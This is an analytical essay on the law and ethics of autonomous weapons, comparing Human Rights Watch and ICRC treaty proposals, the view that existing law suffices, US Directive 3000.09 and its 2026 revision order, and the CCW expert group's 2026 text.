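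Human Rights Watch holds that the dignity objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, because a machine cannot understand what a human life is worth. Most of the case against such a weapon would therefore rest on dignity.

The objection about remedies for victims is partly technical. Engineers might make it easier to trace why a weapon attacked, but a court still couldn't punish the machine, and it would be unfair to convict an operator of a killing they could not have foreseen. Legislators could probably do more than engineers, for instance by requiring the state to compensate victims whoever was at fault.

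### The privacy argument

Human Rights Watch argues that weapons that use AI to select targets threaten privacy long before an attack. A missile-defence gun doesn't need personal data, but software learning to pick out people might need many examples of their faces, voices, ways of walking, phone locations or messages. Few people would knowingly volunteer these for a weapon, and Human Rights Watch considers mass surveillance the most likely source. The weapon would also collect data in use, because it would have to watch people and compare them with its stored records.

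This collection is hard to undo. A person who objects cannot withdraw data that has already shaped a trained model, and with some models an outsider can work out whose data was used in training.

Human rights law allows a state to interfere with privacy only if the interference is lawful, necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. The state must also choose the least intrusive option. Human Rights Watch argues that governments could protect national security by less harmful means than building these weapons. It also considers the data collection disproportionate, and cites a 2021 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights rejected "blanket, indiscriminate retention" of data. Finally, it doubts that developing such a weapon is a legitimate aim, given the other rights the weapon would violate. This last objection adds little, because it holds only if the other objections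 do.

The campaign group Privacy International adds that the usual legal safeguards do not apply. Its *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) lists the European Union's data protection regulation, its AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention as laws with exemptions for defence or national security. Armies can also use data that people posted for their friends. Ukraine has identified Russian soldiers with Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on pictures from social media. Privacy International also disputes the claim that more data makes targeting more accurate, citing reporting on Israel's Lavender software that suggests more data can produce far more targets without improving their quality.

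The strength of the argument depends on what the weapon targets. The Harpy detects radar signals. A drone that targets lorries can be trained on pictures of lorries, and some Ukrainian firms manage with small sets of images. Privacy International is therefore wrong to write as though all autonomous weapons depended on vast amounts of personal data. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, pointed out to journalists in August 2026 that a weapon can be autonomous without any AI, according to the United Nations' *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci* (2026). Human Rights Watch is more careful than Privacy International and limits its claim to weapons that rely on AI, which it says would "likely" require mass surveillance.

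Even weapons that target people differ in how much surveillance they need. The makers of a sentry gun that fires at any human shape could train it on film of paid volunteers walking across a field. A drone that looks for one particular man needs his face or his phone signal, and it may have to scan everyone else in the street to find him. If the drone must tell fighters from civilians by how they behave, its makers need records of how both behave, which probably means watching many civilians. So the harder designers try to make such a weapon respect the rule of distinction, the more surveillance they are likely to need. Human Rights Watch sees a similar problem with bias, because collecting more data about the people whom software misidentifies might reduce the errors but would mean watching marginalised groups more closely.

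The examples from Gaza and Ukraine also involve software that advises people. An army that uses such software collects the data whether or not an officer approves each attack, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of the surveillance in place. Privacy is a good reason to oppose weapons that hunt individuals or sort people by behaviour, but a weak reason to oppose autonomous weapons in general.

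### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The British government was then promising that its weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know how much control that meant. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has control of a sort, but contributes almost nothing to the decision. Article 36 applies the phrase to "when, where and how weapons are used", to their targets, and to their effects.

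Human Rights Watch divides this control into three sets of components, which are easier to see with the imagined drone that hunts a military lorry:

- The decision-making components concern what the operator knows. The operator must understand how the drone works, including what else its target profile might fit.
- The technological components are properties of the drone. It should behave predictably and reliably, and the operator should be able to intervene, which jamming may prevent.
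- The operational components are limits on the mission, such as twenty minutes over a road that is closed to civilians, instead of nine hours over a town.

None of this requires a person to choose the particular lorry. If it did, every autonomous weapon would fail by definition, leaving none to regulate. A person can control the attack by limiting it tightly enough to know roughly what will happen. Strength in one component may make up for weakness in another. For example, a poor radio link matters less over an empty stretch of sea. But a short mission doesn't help much if the operator has no idea what the software will attack.

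Human Rights Watch sets no minimum for any component, so two governments could both accept the phrase and still disagree about the same drone. Supporters can fairly reply that the law of war already depends on such judgements. Armies have to apply the rule of proportionality, for example, even though nobody has put a number on "excessive" civilian harm.

### The treaty Human Rights Watch wants

The proposed treaty would begin with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because the duty concerns what people do rather than a type of machine, it would also cover future technology. The phrase "use of force" means the duty would apply to police as well as armies.

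The treaty would then forbid states to develop, produce or use two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is a weapon that by its nature operates without meaningful human control. A drone that rewrote its own target profile during flight, in ways its operator couldn't foresee, would presumably qualify. The Harpy might not, since an operator could send it out for a few minutes over a known radar site or for hours over a wide area. The treaty's remaining rules would require armies to keep weapons like the Harpy under control through limits on time, area and targets.

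The other kind of weapon prohibited by the treaty is any autonomous weapon that targets people, even under good human control. A sentry gun that fires only at people inside a fenced strip, while a trained supervisor watches and can switch it off, would still be illegal because its target profile describes human beings. This prohibition follows from the objection based on human dignity. Human Rights Watch objects to letting a machine apply force to people on the basis of such a profile, and calls this "digital dehumanization".

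Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want states to negotiate in a forum that decides by vote. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) blames the lack of progress under the CCW mainly on its consensus rule, which lets one country block what all the others accept. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, though a country can want one without accepting both bans.

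### The Red Cross position

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011. From 2015 it asked states to agree on limits, but did not say whether they should be legally binding. In May 2021 it decided that they should be. The ICRC (2021) recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, and restrictions on all others. Its advocacy paper of June 2026, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

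The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if people cannot "sufficiently understand", predict and explain its effects. Its software may be opaque, or it may keep learning in the field and change what it attacks. The ICRC argues that existing law already forbids some of these weapons as indiscriminate, because their users cannot limit the effects as the law requires. A treaty would make clear which of these weapons are forbidden.

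The ban on targeting people would go further than existing law. A warship is a military target whatever its crew is doing, but whether a soldier may lawfully shoot a person depends on what that person does. Civilians can join the fighting and leave it again, and soldiers surrender or react to wounds in too many ways for a target profile to list. Someone who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may not be one when it arrives. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Even in a trench that holds only enemy soldiers, some may be wounded or trying to surrender.

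The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to what it calls "death by algorithm". A person who could lawfully kill may still decide not to, and a machine removes that chance. The ICRC applies this concern to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but considers it most serious for those that target them directly. A drone that attacks military lorries is a difficult case. It kills the driver too, but the ban on targeting people wouldn't stop it because its target profile is a lorry.

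Such a drone would instead face the ICRC's proposed restrictions, which would limit how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area and how many times it may strike. The ICRC also suggests keeping these weapons away from civilians, and wants a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off. It would allow them to attack only things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. That would exclude a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries troops but stops being one once it returns to its normal route. A drone launched earlier might not detect the change.

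In August 2026 the ICRC asked the CCW's expert group to add two of these rules to its draft report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed banning weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words come from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines, which the ICRC cites as its precedent. This wording also avoids the argument over whether a mine "selects" its victim.

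The ban on targeting people would not have applied to the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia if its software was looking for propane tanks, as Ukrainian officials reported. The other rule would probably have made the attack illegal, because a petrol station is not military by nature, even if an army sometimes fills its lorries there.

The ICRC argues for a ban partly on the grounds that armies do not yet use autonomous weapons to target people directly. Gisel told journalists in August 2026 that there was still no confirmed evidence of this, though he thought weapons were heading that way. The same day, Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC, warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Confirmation of the reported test near Chasiv Yar would weaken the ICRC's argument from existing practice,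 but it would also make the matter look more urgent.

The two organisations' proposals have become very similar. When the ICRC announced its position in 2021, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* praised the structure of its rules and its call for a treaty. They still differ over human control, which Human Rights Watch wants to write into the treaty as a duty, while the ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that it should guide the drafting even if the treaty doesn't expressly require it. The difference could matter for a drone that behaves exactly as expected but can't be called back. Human Rights Watch might want to ban it for lack of control, whereas the ICRC would have no reason to call it unpredictable and would rely on its rules about supervision.

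### The objection that human soldiers commit atrocities

People also massacre civilians, shoot prisoners and fire in panic. A machine feels no fear or anger, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, so armies might save lives by letting machines decide in some cases whether to shoot.

Bonnie Docherty, the 2025 report's lead author, accepts that soldiers and police officers often violate human rights "egregiously" but thinks replacing them with machines would be worse. People can respect the rights of others, and most do so every day. They also understand punishment and can change their behaviour to avoid it. Most people are reluctant to kill, and Human Rights Watch counts this reluctance as a protection beyond what the law requires.

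The ICRC rejects the comparison between humans and machines, because people decide to launch an autonomous weapon just as they decide to fire a rifle. It instead compares people who choose the specific targets they attack with people who don't. The ICRC argues that the second group will find it harder to foresee and limit the harm, whatever their faults or virtues. For the same reason, it disputes that autonomy makes weapons more precise. An army can have better sensors or more accurate guidance and still let a person choose the target.

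This is the better reply, because it rules out comparing a perfect machine with the worst soldier. But it doesn't establish that autonomous weapons would wrongly kill more people. The ICRC infers that from how the weapons work, without casualty figures. A tired operator with a poor video link can also choose the wrong lorry. Docherty's argument relies on people's ability to respect rights, but doesn't establish how often they will do so under fire. If autonomous weapons turned out to make fewer fatal mistakes, opponents would have to argue that human choice and responsibility are worth some additional deaths.

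### The precedent of blinding lasers

Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers to show that states can outlaw a weapon in advance. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The ICRC credits the protocol with stopping blinding lasers before their use became widespread, and wants another CCW protocol to do the same for the worst autonomous weapons.

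The comparison with the 1995 laser protocol works best for autonomous weapons that target people. A ban on these weapons would also prohibit only one use of a technology, and it could still come before they are common. The comparison is weaker for autonomous weapons in general, which the ICRC acknowledges already exist and are spreading fast. Armies also gave up less in 1995, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier, while a drone maker in Ukraine may see autonomy as the only way to hit a moving target beyond the reach of a radio link.

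The consensus process that produced the laser protocol has so far failed to produce one on autonomous weapons. On 20 November 2026 the ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference had not agreed to start negotiations. Two weeks later *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, returned to the narrower demand for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

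## The case that existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a new treaty generally accept that the law limits autonomous weapons, but they think the existing law of war does this well enough. At the November 2026 conference, according to the legal news service Jurist, Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Supporters also say that autonomous weapons could spare civilians and that armies will need them.

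### Duties that fall on people

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, not on their weapons. An officer who sends a drone over a market town with a target profile that also fits delivery vans has probably broken the law and can't blame the drone for picking a van. American policy also places responsibility on people. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

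Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in military law, made the argument at length in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They distinguished weapons that are always unlawful from attacks that are unlawful because of how a weapon was used. A weapon is always unlawful if a treaty bans it, if it causes unnecessary suffering, or if its users can't aim it at a military target or can't limit its effects. A contagious disease meets the last condition because nobody can stop it from spreading, but an autonomous weapon doesn't meet it just because software picks the target. They thought that even a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians could be lawful in a place without civilians, such as a remote desert or the high seas.

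### Warships in the open sea and in a strait

Suppose a navy has an autonomous weapon that finds and attacks enemy warships by their shape and radar signals. In tests it recognises 95% of warships and mistakes 1% of other ships for warships. A reconnaissance aircraft has just searched a patch of open ocean and found four enemy warships and nothing else. The commander launches the weapon with a time limit too short for any other ship to reach the area. The attack is probably lawful, even though nobody chooses which of the four ships the weapon hits, because there are no other ships in the area for it to hit by mistake.

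The four warships then sail into a strait with 200 merchant ships, ferries and fishing boats. If the weapon examined every vessel, it would on average match 3.8 warships and 2 civilian ships, so about a third of its matches would be wrong. Launching it there would almost certainly be unlawful. The commander could raise the confidence threshold. If the weapon then recognised only 70% of warships but mistook just 0.1% of other ships, about one match in fifteen would be wrong. The law sets no permitted error rate, so the commander would have to consider what else was feasible, such as having a person check each match over a radio link.

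Even a correct match could lead to an unlawful attack if the warship were beside a crowded ferry. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that people could set limits on civilian harm in advance, for instance by forbidding an attack when another vessel is too close. But the military value of a target changes during a battle. Sinking a warship that is about to fire on a fleet matters more than sinking a damaged one on its way home, and a limit set an hour earlier can't reflect that.

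The weapon is the same in the open sea and in the strait, and only the commander's decision to use it in the strait is unlawful. Some opponents of autonomous weapons agree about the open sea. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues against using them in close ground combat but thinks they may work in the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

The example is a good objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but neither Human Rights Watch nor the ICRC proposes that. To answer them, supporters of existing law need a similar case in which the targets are people. Such a case is harder to find because soldiers can surrender or be wounded after the launch.

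### What the law leaves open

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replies that international law governs human decisions, so it misses what is new about these weapons, many of which are black boxes that adapt to their surroundings. This goes too far, because the law covers the human decision to launch a weapon. A better objection is that the law doesn't make clear how much the person launching the weapon must know. The drone that hunts a lorry could be lawful if the law lets it do some of the checking after launch, as Sari argues, and unlawful otherwise. According to Jurist, most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

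In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that states should fill gaps in existing law gradually, through published policies and shared standards, because treaty drafters would have to guess how the technology would develop. The United States has since taken this approach, and 58 states had endorsed its 2023 political declaration on military AI by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). States can update such a declaration more easily than a treaty, though they can also ignore it more easily.

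Russia puts more weight on national defence. At the conference it cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It had also argued in earlier papers that automation could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's physical or mental state. But the law of war has always balanced military needs against humanitarian ones, so Russia's argument is a reason to write narrow rules but doesn't show that no new rules are needed.

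Armies already accept that commanders don't choose every target. A captain who orders a platoon to take a bridge lets the platoon make most decisions about whom to shoot. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, build on this practice, called mission command, in which a leader sets the aim and the limits and subordinates work out the rest. They consider "meaningful human control" too restrictive because it assumes simple machines that people manage closely. One weakness in comparing machines to soldiers is that a lieutenant has legal duties, can refuse an unlawful order and can go to prison for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

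### Weapon reviews

Supporters of existing law also rely on the weapon reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Parties to the protocol must determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a review can approve a weapon, reject it or set conditions on its use. In the naval example, reviewers could approve the weapon for the open sea and forbid its use in straits. If every state carried out these reviews properly, most of the worst weapons would never be used in battle.

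Researchers know of only a small minority of states that have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons. The protocol doesn't require governments to publish the results, and no outside body checks them. The United States never ratified the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Outsiders also learn little about the Pentagon's additional reviews of autonomous weapons. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

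Software makes the reviewers' work harder. They can test a few rifles and approve thousands of identical ones, but an army can change a drone's software after the review. Ukrainian firms keep retraining their drones' software, so a drone that passed in March might attack different things in June. Tests in clear weather also reveal little about how a drone would perform in fog. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call the present framework "contested and incomplete" and look to oversight throughout a weapon's life. That would mean checking the weapon again after important changes, which an army at war may not want to spend the time on.

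States could improve their reviews of new weapons without banning any, for instance by agreeing on common tests and sharing results. But they would need new commitments, which weakens the claim that existing law is enough.

### The humanitarian argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear or a wish for revenge, and a machine feels neither. It also doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. When a man at a checkpoint reaches into his coat, a soldier may have a second to decide whether the man is armed. A robot can wait to find out, because the army would lose only a robot if he fired.

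Arkin proposed software called an "ethical governor" that would block an attack unless it complied with rules taken from the law of war. He expected such machines to be imperfect but better than people, and he later supported a moratorium until someone could show that they were better.

In March 2018 the United States gave the CCW's expert group its own list of possible benefits for civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves instead of lying in a field for years.
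- Software could make commanders more aware of civilians and civilian buildings nearby.
- It could improve estimates of the harm an attack would cause.
- Automated targeting could hit military targets, as the Congressional Research Service quotes the paper, "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".
- Robots could reduce the need for soldiers to fire at once in self-defence.

Only automated targeting might require an autonomous weapon. A shell can deactivate itself on a timer, and decision-support software can warn an officer about a nearby school. Arkin's point about self-protection also applies to a remotely piloted drone, because its pilot is out of danger and can wait before firing. As the ICRC argues, an army can use accurate weapons and still have people choose the targets.

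Ramos gives the example of leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have prevented this, but still wants a person to decide. By Ramos's account, the mistake came from bad information, not panic or revenge, so a fearless machine with the same information might have fired too.

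Arkin's argument is strongest for killings that result from rage or fear, and for a robot that can hold its position and wait. A small attack drone can't wait long before its battery runs out. The argument also assumes that the army wants a cautious machine. Commanders willing to break the law could load a broader target profile, and the drone couldn't refuse on moral grounds as a soldier might.

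### Speed, jamming, soldiers and rivals

Militaries want autonomous weapons because a crew defending a ship against many missiles can't approve each shot in time, and because jamming cuts off drones from their pilots. They also want to save soldiers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes how the United States sent 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the two crew members of an American F-15E that went down over Iran on 2 April 2026.

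Ukraine's reasons are more immediate. It is fighting a larger army that uses similar weapons. According to CSIS, a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If software did most of this work, one crew could handle many more drones.

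Governments also cite competition with their rivals. American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses those competitors of using AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". CSIS warns that Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But CSIS is inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is. It describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", yet also says nobody has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish.

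These reasons support less autonomy than they may seem to. The need for speed is greatest in missile defence, which the proposed treaties would allow. The rescue in Iran supports using aircraft without crews, but a pilot could fly those from the ground. Fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance help against jamming while a person still picks the target. In a Ukrainian drone crew, only the commander decides whether to attack, so software could replace most of the others without taking over that decision. The military case for autonomy is strongest when a drone has to find a moving target beyond radio range, or when there are more targets than the available commanders can handle.

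Military need also doesn't excuse an army from existing law. In the Chasiv Yar test, ten drones reportedly killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, apparently describing that test: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such a launch would be lawful only if everyone in the area was still a legitimate target when the drones arrived, with no civilians and nobody wounded or surrendering. Existing law therefore forbids careless uses of these weapons, but outsiders would struggle to find out whether a particular launch was careless.

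Fielding autonomous weapons too quickly also carries military risks. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, warned that rushed weapons could kill American or allied troops. An enemy might even trick such a weapon into causing an incident to get an allied country to close its bases or airspace to American forces.

### Directive 3000.09

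The United States relies on existing law internationally but also has detailed rules of its own. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive doesn't prohibit any class of autonomous weapon, though many people have taken it for a ban, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

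Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An American paper from August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they needn't control it by hand. The operator of the lorry-hunting drone might meet this standard by choosing the road, the target profile and the time limit.

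In that respect the standard resembles the meaningful human control that Human Rights Watch wants, but the Pentagon decides for itself how much judgment is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive left key terms ambiguous and still allowed waivers.

Designers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more instructions from the operator, so a drone whose communications are jammed would have to break off.

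The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. If later changes to its software, targets or operating environment go beyond what these officials approved, the weapon needs both approvals again. A weapon approved only for the open ocean, for example, might need another review before a commander could use it in a busy strait.

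Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or that protect uncrewed vehicles. They may target only objects. Phalanx should qualify, but a sentry gun that shoots people would not.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as a jammer that disables a drone.

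The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

Officials disagreed about whether the 2012 directive was meant to slow the development of these weapons. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders treated its review as a bureaucratic barrier. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it had not explained how to start a review and that the 2023 revision did. The revision added some safeguards but probably also made approval easier to get.

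### The 2026 order to rewrite it

In 2026 the Trump administration began to loosen the Pentagon's rules on AI. On 9 January, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. This seems doubtful, because the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as policy on 26 March.

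On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest known text. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a change, but that wouldn't necessarily make a new version public.

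The order exposes a weakness in relying on national policy, which an administration can rewrite in three months without asking any other country. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego describing the existing directive as the basis for "rigorous procedures" that keep these weapons within set areas and let people stop them. A revision could weaken those procedures or make them stricter. CSIS, for example, wants the new directive to cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons, as well as the drones that carry out the attack.

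### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the American armed forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he said Ukraine had shown the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", and promised to combine buying weapons with using them.

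The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't fully exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, and a memo of 30 November sets the timetable. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. Congress would have to authorise a new combatant command, but the memo allows Hegseth to delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

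Despite its name, the command will deal with all kinds of uncrewed machines, including ones that people pilot. Creating it doesn't authorise any weapon to choose its own targets. Its leaders will have to field large numbers of machines quickly, but under the 2023 directive any new autonomous weapon would still need both senior approvals unless it had an exemption or a waiver.

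## The case for a narrower ban with rules for the rest

France, Germany, the Netherlands and many other governments accept that existing law covers autonomous weapons but want to add to it. They would ban only weapons that nobody can use without breaking the law of war. For the rest, they want rules that keep people in charge and limit what the weapons can target and where and how long they can operate. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. In a 2022 working paper, these three countries and Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

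The hypothetical drone that hunts a military lorry would probably be banned if it could change its own target profile in flight. If the profile were fixed, an army could use the drone over a specified road during a set period.

A narrower ban could allow some autonomous weapons that target people, while the treaties that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want would prohibit them all. An army could argue that a fence and warning signs kept civilians away from a sentry gun, but it would still have to explain how the gun would spare a soldier trying to surrender.

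### Why supporters think it is sound

The law of war mainly concerns the harm an attack does, and the legal argument is based on this. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's last session, records the ICRC agreeing with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. People must instead control the weapon's effects in each attack.

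Singapore added in the same debate that a rule requiring constant human control would be impossible to follow in air defence. But a commander can decide beforehand where and when the system operates and what kinds of objects it may hit.

In the warship example, existing law leaves the commander to work out what a careful launch would involve. Shared rules would at least require every commander to limit the area, the time and the types of target, even if they set no figures.

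A ban on using weapons that nobody can use lawfully would largely repeat existing law, which is one objection to the two-tier approach. But the law of war regulates building and selling weapons much less, so a ban on production would add something. So would specific limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, since armies now choose these for themselves. The value of the approach therefore depends heavily on its details, which states argued over throughout 2026.

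### Why supporters think states would accept it

Under a narrower ban, governments could keep their missile defences and wouldn't have to agree that letting a machine target a person is always wrong.

Support for negotiating from the chair's draft has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They included 14 NATO members, among them France and Germany but not Britain, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states and others joined.

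Even the United States accepted the general structure of combining prohibitions with regulations. Its delegate said on 3 September 2026 that the latest draft dealt well with the need for both, according to United Nations transcripts. But the United States could accept that structure in a voluntary document without agreeing to a treaty.

### What the expert group adopted

The group worked for three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and held 30 days of formal meetings. Its mandate was to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether those elements would become a treaty. It adopted a non-binding text on 4 September 2026.

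The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* shows what states were considering before the final year of bargaining. Its definition of a "lethal autonomous weapon system" did not exclude weapons that could be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment.

The final definition's condition about loss of life could have created a large loophole for weapons that their makers describe as anti-vehicle. Just before the adoption, In den Bosch read out an interpretation to prevent this. According to United Nations transcripts, he explained that the words "capable of" also apply to the manner of attack. A drone built to destroy lorries therefore counts if it can kill a driver, whatever its main purpose. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

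In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. An officer who picks out a particular convoy has chosen a specific group, but if the officer loads a profile for military lorries and the drone finds some, the drone has selected targets from a class and counts as an autonomous weapon. This is close to the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But an interpretation read out by a chair is easier to dispute later than words in the text, and Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, expects the unresolved questions about the definition to return in any negotiations.

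### What armies may not use

The December draft prohibited three uses of these weapons:

- Using a weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, can't be aimed at lawful targets, or for some other reason can never comply with the law of war.
- Using a weapon when people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances.
- Using a weapon to attack civilians or civilian objects.

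The rule about effects is the most useful for commanders because it depends on circumstances, such as whether they launch the anti-ship weapon in the open sea or in the strait. None of the three rules prohibits an autonomous weapon from targeting enemy soldiers.

The adopted text kept prohibitions based on the law of war, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later that month. The day before the adoption, however, the chair removed a paragraph on production. The December version barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but let them keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

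In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, as did Cuba, New Zealand, Chile and the Philippines, according to United Nations transcripts from that afternoon. They were right to regret it, because the deleted part of the ban went furthest beyond existing rules on use, and without it the text has no provision against building a weapon that a government could never lawfully fire.

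### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

According to the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. "Context-appropriate" means the amount of control depends on the situation. A drone over a closed road might need little supervision, while the same drone over a town might need constant supervision or have to stay on the ground.

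The draft listed measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the flight.
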